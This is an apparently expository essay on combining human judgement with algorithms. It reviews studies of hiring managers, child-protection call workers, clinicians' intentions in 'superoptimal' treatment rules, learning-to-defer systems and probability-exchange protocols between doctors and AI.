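Managers who interview applicants certainly learn things that a computer test does not measure. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

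Turnover was the firms' main worry, since the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could estimate its effect. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool went unhired. A manager may make many exceptions because she has good private information or because she is biased or mistaken. Managers who made more exceptions should end up with better workers if information were the only reason, but with worse ones if bias or error played a large enough part.

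Managers who made more exceptions to the system's recommendations ended up with worse hires. The analysis covered 91,000 hires by 445 managers and compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed 6% to 7% less time. These managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, making more exceptions was not associated with higher output.

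Some of this has innocent explanations. The data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down appears to have made exceptions. The result held among pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. A manager might also have faced unusually weak green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants who were passed over at first but hired at the same place in a later month. Green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red ones chosen ahead of them, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants also stayed 4% longer than the yellow ones chosen ahead of them, but that estimate is imprecise.

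This comparison probably makes the managers look slightly worse than they were, because it includes only those passed-over applicants whom someone later thought worth hiring. It is still better evidence than the overall correlation, because it compares the person a manager chose with others she could have chosen. Like the judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' bail study, the managers may have had some useful information and still done worse by acting on all their impressions. They also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

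### Child-protection workers and a faulty risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records such as past contact with child services. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

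For a time, a database fault fed the model zeros in place of some true values, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated what the scores should have been. The fault gave the researchers an unusual opportunity, because no agency could ethically show workers false scores as an experiment.

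The 11,802 reports in the study exclude those that the law required the county to investigate. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, call workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They were using something other than the displayed score to recognize which families were at greater risk. The social workers who visited the families also tended to see more risk in the first group, opening a case for more than half of the families investigated in that group and 15% in the second. Nobody knows what they would have found in the families that the call workers screened out.

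Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked only because of the fault. The difference is in the right direction, but workers still investigated most of the families the tool wrongly marked.

The call workers had heard the original phone call and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct values. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to the records a key reason for the workers' success. Some of what the workers knew and the model didn't was therefore data the model was supposed to have, and reading it took training but not necessarily tacit knowledge. All these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and people who have always had a score may be less able to work without one.

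The fault also limits the study to one kind of override. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly judge the workers by the corrected score, so their study shows that people can catch a miscalculation. It provides much less evidence about whether they can tell when a correctly calculated score is wrong, which is what the forecasters and hiring managers were trying to do.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied how the workers' decisions affected racial disparities. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, they compared those decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated as high-risk.

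| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' gap was much smaller than the tool's would have been, but about the same as before they had the tool. It is therefore more accurate to say that they kept the tool from widening the gap than that they reduced it. Under the hypothetical policy, workers would also have investigated more children overall, and a stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap.

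A smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions, and the evidence on accuracy is inconclusive. In the researchers' first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers using it. With corrected data from the county, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. They add that the workers and the tool were assessing different things. The score estimates what will happen to a child over the following months, whereas a worker may be asking whether the child is safe now.

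An algorithm can also correct workers' bias. In a field experiment on a similar tool, *Better Together?* (2025) found that giving workers access to the algorithm reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations among children with low risk scores. The paper suggests that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children and rely less on a stereotype. The direction of the correction may depend on whether the people or the algorithm were more biased to begin with.

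### Keeping the good overrides

An organisation that wants to reduce bad overrides and keep the good ones can start by looking for gaps in the system's data. Merchants contributed most where sales records were short, and call workers did so where the score had lost some of its inputs. Hiring managers' impressions from interviews apparently added little information about who would stay.

Making overrides slightly harder, for example by requiring a supervisor's approval, may also help because it gives operators a reason to let small disagreements go. This would move the hypothetical buyer towards the last row of her table. Allegheny County had such a rule, but the study could not isolate its effect.

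Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording a reason for every change. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. The rule suits unrecorded facts, such as a promotion, because they are easy to write down. It suits tacit knowledge less well, because a planner with a trained sense that something is wrong may be unable to explain it. Planners can also usually invent a reason when they have no evidence, since people readily find explanations for random movements in a sales graph. It makes more sense to log hunches as hunches and check later how they turned out.

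Showing operators their results may not be enough to change their behaviour. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 laboratory study by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that this made the forecasts worse and cost them money. The manufacturers' planners behaved similarly. After they changed a forecast in the wrong direction, their next change was also wrong 33% of the time.

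### Asking only for the adjustment

Another remedy is to ask operators a different question. Organisations usually ask an operator for her own forecast, which an algorithm can then use as an input. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking instead for the "private information adjustment", which is how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for information that she has but it doesn't use. They prove, in simplified models, that this leads to more accurate predictions if people make random errors.

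To produce a whole forecast, the buyer estimates ordinary sales from figures the system already has, then adds the effect of the festival. She makes errors in both steps. The first step is unnecessary because the system does it better, but the algorithm cannot remove her errors in it from the forecast. If she reports only the adjustment for the festival, it contains only the errors from the second step. If she made no random errors, it would not matter which she reported, because the algorithm could subtract ordinary sales from her forecast and recover the same adjustment.

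Suppose that 40 of the 49 units of variance in the buyer's random errors come from estimating ordinary sales and 9 from judging the effect of the news. An algorithm that has learned her average bias can remove it and give her answer the best fixed weight. The squared error that remains, again leaving out what nobody could foresee, is

Var(h) × Var(e) / (Var(h) + Var(e))

This is 33 if she gives a whole forecast (100 × 49 / 149) and 8 if she gives only the adjustment (100 × 9 / 109), even though she knows the same things in both cases.

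The question also makes it natural to answer "zero" when she has no news, unlike a request for a forecast. It leaves room for tacit knowledge, because she can answer "20 fewer" without being able to explain why. But she must know what the algorithm has already taken into account. If the festival happens every year and the system's forecast already reflects it, based on past sales, adding 30 units for the festival will count it twice.

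## Letting an algorithm use the operator's verdict

An operator who has only an uneasy feeling about a case may not be able to quantify it, even as an adjustment to the system's forecast, but she can usually say what she would do. If a doctor would send one patient to intensive care but not another with an identical record, she has probably noticed a difference between them. An algorithm can use her choice as evidence of that difference even if she can't say what it is.

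Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, call this choice the person's intent, meaning the action she is about to take. They treat it as a proxy for every unrecorded factor that influenced her, including factors she is unaware of. It might reflect tacit knowledge, a fact the patient's family told her, or a bad mood. Data on past outcomes can show how useful the intent is for choosing an action, even though the intent doesn't reveal which of these influenced her.

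### The greedy casino

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) explains the idea with an imaginary casino that exploits its customers' habits. Sober gamblers play machine 1 when the lights are steady and machine 2 when they are blinking. Drunk gamblers do the reverse. Half the gamblers are drunk, the lights blink half the time, and the gamblers don't realise that drink or the lights affect their choice. Sensors in the machines detect who is drunk, and the casino sets the chances of winning accordingly.

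| Gambler | Lights | Usual choice | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Steady | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Steady | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who choose their own machines win 15% of the time, the average of 10%, 10%, 20% and 20%. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so state inspectors run a randomised trial in which they pay gamblers to play randomly assigned machines. Each machine pays out exactly 30% of the time in the trial, so the casino passes.

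Both machines pay out 15% of the time for people who choose them and 30% of the time for people who play at random, so neither set of results gives a gambler a reason to prefer one machine. Standard learning algorithms, which try both machines and favour the one that has paid more, do no better here than choosing at random.

The gambler's intention indicates which machine gives her better odds. Someone about to play machine 1 is either sober under steady lights or drunk under blinking ones. She would win 15% of the time on machine 1 but 45% of the time on machine 2 (the average of 50% and 40%). Someone about to play machine 2 would win 15% of the time there and 45% on machine 1. A player who notices which machine she wants and plays the other one therefore wins 45% of the time. Knowing the whole payout table and seeing the lights and the sensor reading would not improve her odds.

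The general rule is to choose the action a with the highest value of

E[Y_a | I = i]

where I is the intended action, i is what the person intends this time, and Y_a is the outcome that action a would produce. An ordinary algorithm maximises E[Y_a], the average over everyone, whatever they intended.

A player can find the 45% by asking people what they intend and then randomising within each group. With only two options, she can also calculate it from the figures above. The trial's 30% for machine 2 averages the win rates of two equal groups, people who wanted that machine and people who didn't. Those who wanted it win 15% of the time, so the others must win 45% for the average to be 30%.

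In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard algorithm won about 150 fewer times than the best possible player. An algorithm that took the intention as an extra input fell short by about 11 wins, and one that also started with data on ordinary gamblers' results fell short by about 1.

The subtraction no longer works with more than two options. Forney and colleagues describe a casino with four machines, where gamblers win 20% of the time when they choose a machine themselves and 40% when it is chosen at random. The trial result for each machine mixes three groups of people who wanted a different one, and arithmetic can't separate them. Instead, the player has to note which machine she wants each time, then play one chosen at random. She will find that she should always play the machine after the one she wants (or the first, if she wants the last), which wins 60% of the time.

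### Rules that use a clinician's intention

Acting on intention rarely fails as consistently in real environments as it does in the casino. *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) applies the same reasoning to medicine, where the treatment a clinician intends usually has some merit but may not be the best choice. Let L be the patient's recorded features, A the treatment the clinician intends, and Y_a the outcome under treatment a. The usual optimal rule chooses the a that maximises E[Y_a | L]. The paper's "superoptimal" rule also takes the clinician's intention into account, choosing the a that maximises E[Y_a | L, A].

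The superoptimal rule does at least as well as both the clinician and the usual optimal rule, because it is the best of all rules that can use L and A. Those rules include the usual optimal rule, which uses only L, and the clinician's own, which always follows A.

Suppose a hospital uses patients' records to sort them into three groups of equal size, and a doctor would send half of each group to intensive care. The table shows how many percentage points intensive care would add to patients' chance of survival.

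| Group | Patients she would send | Patients she would not send | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +4 | Send everyone |
| 2 | +12 | −6 | Do what she intends |
| 3 | −8 | +4 | Do the opposite |

The usual optimal rule can use only each group's average (+7, +3 and −2), so it sends everyone in groups 1 and 2 and nobody in group 3. The next table shows how much each way of deciding raises survival compared with sending nobody.

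| Who decides | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | +5 | +6 | −4 | +2.3 |
| Usual optimal rule | +7 | +3 | 0 | +3.3 |
| Superoptimal rule | +7 | +6 | +2 | +5.0 |

Stensrud and colleagues prove that when there are two treatments, a superoptimal rule always has the clinician follow the usual algorithm, follow her own judgement or do the opposite of what she intends, depending on the kind of record. A hospital could therefore introduce such a rule as guidance on when to override an algorithm it already has.

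If clinicians act only on what the record contains, the superoptimal rule and the usual one are identical, so a superoptimal rule that does better is a sign that clinicians have useful private information, as in the swap test of Alur and colleagues. Yet developers who learn a rule from past treatment records often assume that nothing outside the record affected both the treatment and the outcome. A hospital that accepts this assumption can't consistently accept its doctors' claim that they see something important that the algorithm misses.

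An operator's intention can be informative and still not worth using. Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, give an example in which the best action depends on one recorded fact and one hidden fact. The algorithm uses only the recorded fact, and the operator acts only on the hidden one, which she may misread. Their formulas give these average rewards:

| How often she reads the hidden fact correctly | Operator alone | Algorithm alone | Algorithm that also uses her choice |
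|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0% | −0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Her choice improves the algorithm's decisions only if she is right more than 70% or less than 30% of the time. An operator who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right. If she is right 60% of the time, her choice still carries some information about the hidden fact, but never enough to change the best action.

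Wang, Shi and Qi also state that the combined rule beats both parties only if the best action for some records is the opposite of whatever the operator intends. This condition holds among cases with the same record but is too strict for a mixed population. In the hospital example, groups 1 and 2 contain no such patients, yet across those groups the combined rule raises survival by 6.5 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the doctor and 5 for the usual rule.

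### Doing the opposite of what the doctor intends

Stensrud and colleagues give a historical case in which a seemingly absurd rule, reversing the doctor's decision, would have saved lives. In the nineteenth century, doctors sent women to elite teaching wards when they expected complications. The Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that these women died more often of childbed fever. They were the most likely to need surgery, and the physicians who operated on them often came straight from autopsies without washing their hands. For some women, the best available rule would have been to avoid the ward their doctors had chosen.

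The better solution was for the physicians to wash their hands, which removed any reason to avoid the ward. Stensrud and colleagues therefore suggest treating such a result as a warning that something is wrong with current practice, and looking for the cause. An organisation that simply automated the reversal would improve its outcomes but might never learn why its experts were going wrong.

### Intensive care in British hospitals

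Stensrud and colleagues tried their method on data from 13,011 patients whom doctors at 48 British hospitals had referred for possible intensive care. The hospitals admitted 10,478 of them to intensive care within four hours. The recorded features were age, sex and a score for organ failure.

Simply comparing admitted patients with the rest would be misleading, because doctors admit the patients who worry them most. The researchers instead used the number of occupied beds. A full unit makes prompt admission less likely, and they assumed it didn't affect survival in any other way.

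| Rule | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the hospitals did | 86% | 85% to 86% |
| Usual optimal rule | 93% | 40% to 100% |
| Superoptimal rule | 97% | 77% to 100% |

The estimates are in the order that the theory predicts, but the intervals are so wide that the superoptimal rule might be worse than what the hospitals already did. The guarantee applies to the true best rule, which may differ from the rule that researchers estimate from limited data. The data also record what happened to each patient rather than what the doctor wanted, and some patients may have missed prompt admission because no bed was free.

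Bed occupancy may also help to interpret the doctor's decision. A doctor might admit everyone when plenty of beds are free, but only patients who look severely ill when few are. Admission on a busy day would then be stronger evidence of severe illness than admission on a quiet day. Estimated survival under a rule that also used occupancy was 98%, with an equally wide interval.

### When the operator can be left out

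If the operator's choice depends only on information the algorithm already has, leaving her out does not make the decisions worse. Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) prove this in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* for long sequences of decisions in which each treatment can affect the patient's later condition. If her choice depends on other information, it may contain something the algorithm cannot learn by collecting more data of the kind it already has. Zhang and Bareinboim use this point to argue against the view that people are useful only while a system is learning.

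In a simulated example, a physician sees a patient regularly and decides each time whether to give a drug. The physician knows the patient's hormone level, mood and financial situation. For privacy reasons, the algorithm receives only the hormone level.

| Who decides | Visits with a good health score |
|---|---|
| Physician | 19% |
| Random choice | 49% |
| Algorithm without the physician's choice | 50% |
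| Algorithm with the physician's choice | 79% |

The physician does much worse than chance, yet the algorithm does far better with the physician's choices than without them. As in the casino, the best policy is always to do the opposite of what the physician chooses. A real physician would probably not be wrong so consistently, and a hospital could record mood and finances if privacy rules allowed it.

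An organisation may have too few operators to ask one about every case. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore limited how often the algorithm could consult the physician. The algorithm achieved about 11% of the possible gain when it could consult the physician in up to 10% of cases, 46% when the limit was 50%, and 88% when the limit was 90%. The gain was roughly proportional to the limit because the physician's choice was equally useful at both hormone levels. Where its usefulness varies between cases, a measure such as boundary regret could help decide when to ask.

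### Following the operator until switching pays

If an algorithm uses the operator's intention at every step of a long treatment, she may have to keep reporting what she would have done even after it takes over. She has little reason to think hard about a choice that nobody will carry out, and she may stop giving reliable answers if the algorithm has contradicted her several times. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, propose following the operator's decisions at first and then switching to the algorithm once, at the best time for each patient.

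After the switch, the algorithm needs no further input from her. It uses the patient's record, her earlier decisions and what she intended at the moment of switching. This "initiation" rule does at least as well on average as the operator alone or the usual algorithm alone, because the possible rules include never switching and switching at the start. A rule that kept using her intentions to the end could do better, but only if she kept reporting them truthfully.

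The researchers find the best time to switch by working backwards. At the last decision, they compare the operator's intended treatment with the alternative for every combination of patient history and intention. This gives the value of still being under the operator's care at that stage. At the decision before, they compare that value with the value of switching immediately, and they repeat this step back to the first decision. Patients with different histories may switch at different times.

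Letting doctors make the early decisions makes sense if the database improves over time. At the start, a doctor may notice frailty, subtle symptoms or a reluctance to take pills, none of which is in the database. Months later, the database contains the patient's response to treatment and its side effects, so the doctor relies less on information the database lacks. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial of a computer program for dosing blood thinners. For 79% of the patients assigned to the program, doctors chose the doses during the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for them to trust it. Patients assigned to the program had better-controlled clotting than those given standard care, but the trial did not test whether three weeks was the best time to switch.

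Their main example is chronic lower back pain. In an American trial, 630 patients were to receive either the drug duloxetine or a self-care programme, and three months later either exercise with manual therapy or a form of psychotherapy. The trial did not record what the patients' physicians would have recommended, so Laurendeau and colleagues simulated 630 trial patients and another 1,000 whose physicians chose both treatments. They tested the rules on 20,000 new simulated patients, using a score on which higher numbers mean less pain and disruption.

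| Who decides | Original simulation | Modified simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians throughout | 9.80 | 8.64 |
| Usual optimal rule | 9.88 | 10.55 |
| Initiation rule | 10.10 | 11.23 |

The initiation rule did best in both simulations, but only by a small margin in the original. In the modified version, the researchers changed how strongly a factor outside the record affected patients' response to each treatment. The pain scale runs only from 0 to 10, so averages above 10 cannot come from real patients' scores. These results illustrate the theorem but do not show how much physicians treating back pain know that an algorithm doesn't.

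### Recording what the clinician would have done

These rules need data on which treatment the clinician would have chosen, which ordinary randomised trials don't record. For a single decision, researchers could collect this by asking the clinician a question such as "Would you promptly admit this patient to intensive care?" before randomising. Researchers already ask patients a similar question in patient preference trials.

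For a single choice between two treatments, an ordinary trial can still be enough if researchers also have records of clinicians' usual decisions and the outcomes. They can then do the same subtraction as in the casino for each kind of patient. The trial and the records must come from the same population, because clinicians in another hospital might notice different things or admit different patients.

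These two datasets are not enough for a sequence of decisions. To learn whether to switch after the first treatment for back pain, researchers need patients whose physician chose the first treatment and whose second treatment was assigned at random. Neither dataset includes such patients, because the trial assigned both treatments at random and physicians chose both in the ordinary records.

Laurendeau and colleagues propose a trial in which everyone starts under ordinary care and some patients enter the randomised part at each stage. With two decisions and two treatments each time, this design has seven arms, compared with four in an ordinary sequential trial. Some existing studies have a similar design. In one, researchers recruited and followed 856 women aged 45 to 64, then offered treatment to a random selection of those with frequent or severe hot flushes. Such a study can help find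 the best time to switch if it also records the women's earlier treatments.

### When the operator's intentions change

A rule that relies on operators' intentions also depends on operators continuing to form them as they did when researchers collected the data. This is least likely when the rule reverses those intentions. Suppose the gamblers hear that the other machine pays 45% and want to play it instead. An algorithm that still reverses their choice will send them back to the machine that pays 15%.

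Operators may also misreport their intentions on purpose. A doctor who knows that the system reverses a "no" for certain patients can give whichever answer gets the treatment she wants. Her answer then no longer means what it meant in the data. Dessein's informed subordinate, who slants his reports to influence the boss, creates the same problem.

Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they would have done if they had never seen the study's results. This may work for a while, but a doctor who has changed her practice may soon be unable to answer. The usual optimal rule is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't use her intention.

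Another option is to show the doctor the rule's advice for each possible intention. The advice might be to follow whatever she had planned for one patient, but to use intensive care for another even if she had planned against it. She can then use the advice without telling anyone her plan. But because she is also free to reject the advice, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. To find out whether she decides better with the advice, researchers would have to record her intentions before and after she sees it.

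### Sending whole cases to the operator

Asking for an intention in every case takes the operator's time even when the algorithm will ignore the answer. A method called learning to defer avoids this by letting the algorithm decide some cases alone and sending the rest to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem in this form. If every mistake is equally bad, the ideal rule is to send a case with recorded features x to the operator when

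P(operator is right | x) − c > P(model's best answer is right | x)

where c is the cost of her time, measured in mistakes. With several experts, the case goes to the one for whom the left-hand side is highest.

The operator's private information enters through the first probability. If she often notices something important in a certain kind of case, her record on those cases will be better than the model's, and the algorithm will learn to send them to her, even without data on what she noticed.

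In the hospital example, the best division would leave groups 1 and 3 to the usual optimal rule and send group 2 to the doctor. Survival would rise by 4.3 points on average, compared with 5.0 for the superoptimal rule, and the doctor would assess only a third of the patients. The 0.7-point difference comes from group 3, where the doctor's intention is valuable only because the superoptimal rule reverses it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar division for radiology.

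Deferral can fail when the operator would have noticed an unusual fact, because the algorithm decides who gets the case before she has looked at it. If it assigns a high probability to pneumonia and keeps the case, she has no chance to point out that the patient has no cough. Deferral works best where the record shows which kinds of cases are likely to contain something worth noticing.

Such a system is hard to train directly on its number of mistakes, because a tiny change in the model usually leaves that number the same and so gives standard training methods no signal for how to adjust the model. Researchers replace the count with a smoother measure, called a surrogate loss, and try to prove that minimising it leads to the right rule. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) does this for a method that estimates the probability of each answer separately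 from each expert's chance of being right.

### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

A much simpler method is to ask the operator and the AI for a probability each and combine them by a fixed formula, such as trusting whichever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that this can perform badly even if both are calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the patients she gives an 80% chance of illness are ill.

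Suppose a doctor and an AI each assess 100 patients at two hospitals. Their estimates have the same pattern at both, but the illness is distributed differently.

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Ill at first hospital | Ill at second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated at both hospitals. For instance, the doctor gives 50 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 40 of them are. If either the doctor or the AI decides alone and treats everyone with an estimate above 50%, then 70% of the decisions are correct.

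| Rule | Correct at first hospital | Correct at second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone, or AI alone | 70% | 70% |
| Follow whichever is more confident | 60% | 80% |
| Treat only if both estimates are above 50% | 80% | 60% |

An estimate of 80% is further from 50% than one of 40%, so following the more confident party means treating all 20 patients on whom they disagree. Treating them is always wrong at the first hospital and always right at the second. Averaging the two estimates gives 60% for these patients and leads to the same decisions. Neither party's own track record shows which hospital they are in.

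Peng and colleagues show that the problem is general. They set a very low standard, calling a rule reliable if it does at least as well as the less accurate party in every possible setting. Every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision either fails this standard in some setting or essentially always follows the same party.

The exception is when a calibrated operator gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. She is then right whatever the AI's estimate, so following her is safe. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious errors, as in Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg. An estimate of 95% isn't enough, because it is accurate only on average and may be far too high in the cases where the other party disagrees.

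The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that averaging usually fails. Majority votes and averages often work well when people make independent errors, but an organisation can't count on independent errors if its operators and its AI use the same evidence. It can instead collect joint data, recording the operator's judgement, the AI's output and the outcome for each case. Twenty disagreements with known outcomes would be enough to tell the two hospitals apart.

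Superoptimal rules and learning to defer both need this kind of data. Collecting it takes experts' time, because they must judge cases that the algorithm might later handle alone. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses this problem by limiting how often the system consults experts while it learns to defer.

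## Exchanging information with the AI during the decision

No fixed formula reliably combines one probability from a doctor with one from an AI. The doctor and the AI can do better by taking turns revising their estimates in light of each other's. The mathematician Robert Aumann laid the groundwork for this in 1976, when he considered two people who start from the same beliefs, learn different things and update by Bayes' rule. Suppose their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Aumann proved that the probabilities must then be equal, even if neither person has revealed any evidence.

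In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two people with the same prior beliefs but different information can reach agreement by announcing their probabilities in turn. Exchanging probabilities suits tacit knowledge because an operator can give a probability that reflects a hunch she can't explain.

### Pooling facts without stating them

Suppose a doctor and an AI must decide whether a patient with abdominal pain needs surgery. Half of such patients need it, and operating is the better choice if the chance that this patient does is above 50%. The AI has a scan and a blood test. The doctor has pressed on the patient's abdomen and noticed a reaction that she would find hard to describe. The numbers, though not the medical story, come from an abstract example in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026).

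The scan moves the chance 20 points up or down. The doctor's finding moves it another 15 points in the same direction if it fits the scan, and 15 points back if it conflicts. The blood test moves the chance 10 points in the direction of the doctor's finding if the two agree, and 10 points the other way if they conflict. Each result is as likely as its opposite, so the AI can't use the blood test until it has some indication of what the doctor found.

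For patients whose scan points towards surgery, the exchange goes as follows.

| Doctor's finding | Blood test | AI's first estimate | Doctor's estimate | AI's second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the scan | Supports the finding | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Fits the scan | Contradicts the finding | 70% | 85% | 75% |
| Conflicts with the scan | Supports the finding | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| Conflicts with the scan | Contradicts the finding | 70% | 55% | 65% |

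The AI can infer from the doctor's answer of 55% that her finding conflicts with the scan, but not what the finding was. It can then interpret the blood test, and its second estimate matches the one it would make with all three facts. In the third row, that estimate falls below 50% and the best action changes.

If the doctor and the AI had exchanged only recommendations, they would have missed this. The doctor recommends surgery at 55% just as she does at 85%, so her recommendation gives the AI no new information and its estimate stays at 70%. If we also count patients whose scan points the other way, they would choose the wrong action a quarter of the time.

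### What the exchange requires

Aumann assumes that both parties are perfect Bayesians who share a correct prior, and no doctor meets that standard. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a weaker condition called conversation calibration. Among cases where a party gives the same estimate after the same message from the other party, that estimate has to be right on average. For example, of the patients for whom the AI has just given 70% and the doctor answers 55%, 55% must turn out to need surgery. Neither party needs a prior or has to take the whole conversation into account.

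At the first of the two hypothetical hospitals in the previous section, no patient was ill when the doctor estimated an 80% chance of illness and the AI estimated 40%. A doctor there who meets the condition would start at 80%, see the AI's 40% and answer 0%. At the second hospital, where all such patients were ill, she would answer 100%. To meet the condition, she must have learned how such disagreements usually turn out at her hospital.

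The condition also limits how long the two can go on disagreeing. Let y be 1 if the patient needs surgery and 0 otherwise, p the last estimate and q the reply. If q is right on average for each combination of p and q, then

E[(p − y)²] − E[(q − y)²] = E[(q − p)²]

So every revision reduces the average squared error by the average square of its size. In the surgery example, the doctor moves the estimate by 0.15 and reduces the error by 0.0225. If the two still differ by more than ε in more than a share δ of cases, the next round must reduce the average squared error by at least ε²δ. That error starts at no more than 1, so this can happen at most 1/(ε²δ) times.

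The doctor and the AI might need up to 1,000 messages per case to come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases. The surgery example took only three messages, but a worst-case limit this high offers little reassurance to a busy ward. In another version of the protocol, the doctor names only the treatment she would choose, and the limit is 1/(εδ), or 100 messages for comparable figures. Here ε is how much worse each may consider the other's choice than their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. They may agree on a treatment quickly because the messages leave out something important, as the surgery example shows.

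Collina and colleagues give a procedure that makes any predictive model meet their condition, but they have to assume that the operator meets it too. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment probably would not have met it, because they counted shared evidence twice.

### When agreement leaves information out

Even ideal reasoners can agree without pooling what they know. Suppose a transplant will succeed if the donor and patient have the same tissue type and fail otherwise, and the two possible types are equally common. The doctor knows the patient's type and the AI has the donor's. Each puts the chance of success at 50%, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other, though the two facts together would show whether the transplant will succeed.

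*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract version of this example and works out when agreement pools information. The main condition is that whenever the two parties' combined facts predict the outcome better than a constant guess, at least one party's facts must also do so on their own, if only slightly. The tissue types fail this condition because each is useless without the other. The researchers also prove that when two ideal Bayesians agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear formula using both parties' facts. Exchanging estimates is therefore safest when each fact has its own effect on the outcome. If the meaning of one fact depends on another, someone may have to state the fact itself.

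Shi and colleagues tested the exchange of estimates using AI agents in place of people. Two language models each saw half the cells of a small maze and took turns advising on the next move. For three of the four models tested, giving probabilities in words worked no better than naming a move. The researchers then corrected the probabilities using the outcomes of past exchanges, and after four rounds the models solved at least twice as many mazes as with uncorrected probabilities. For one model, much of this gain came from learning that the right move was rarely up or left. An organisation could correct its operators' estimates in the same way if it kept records of past exchanges, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

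### Putting the case into words

With a language model, an operator can describe the facts of a case in addition to giving a number, but she has to decide which facts to mention, and a randomised study by Bean and colleagues shows that this can go badly. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of the study's medical scenarios, while participants who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. The study's 1,298 participants were all members of the public.

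*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that people did no better with the models than without them, largely because they struggled to give the models the necessary context. The two percentages alone can't establish this explanation, since people may also have ignored correct suggestions. But the participants were acting out scenarios the researchers had given them, so they could have said whatever they left out.

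People often leave facts out because they don't realise those facts matter. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which examines real conversations about health, describes a patient who asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge.

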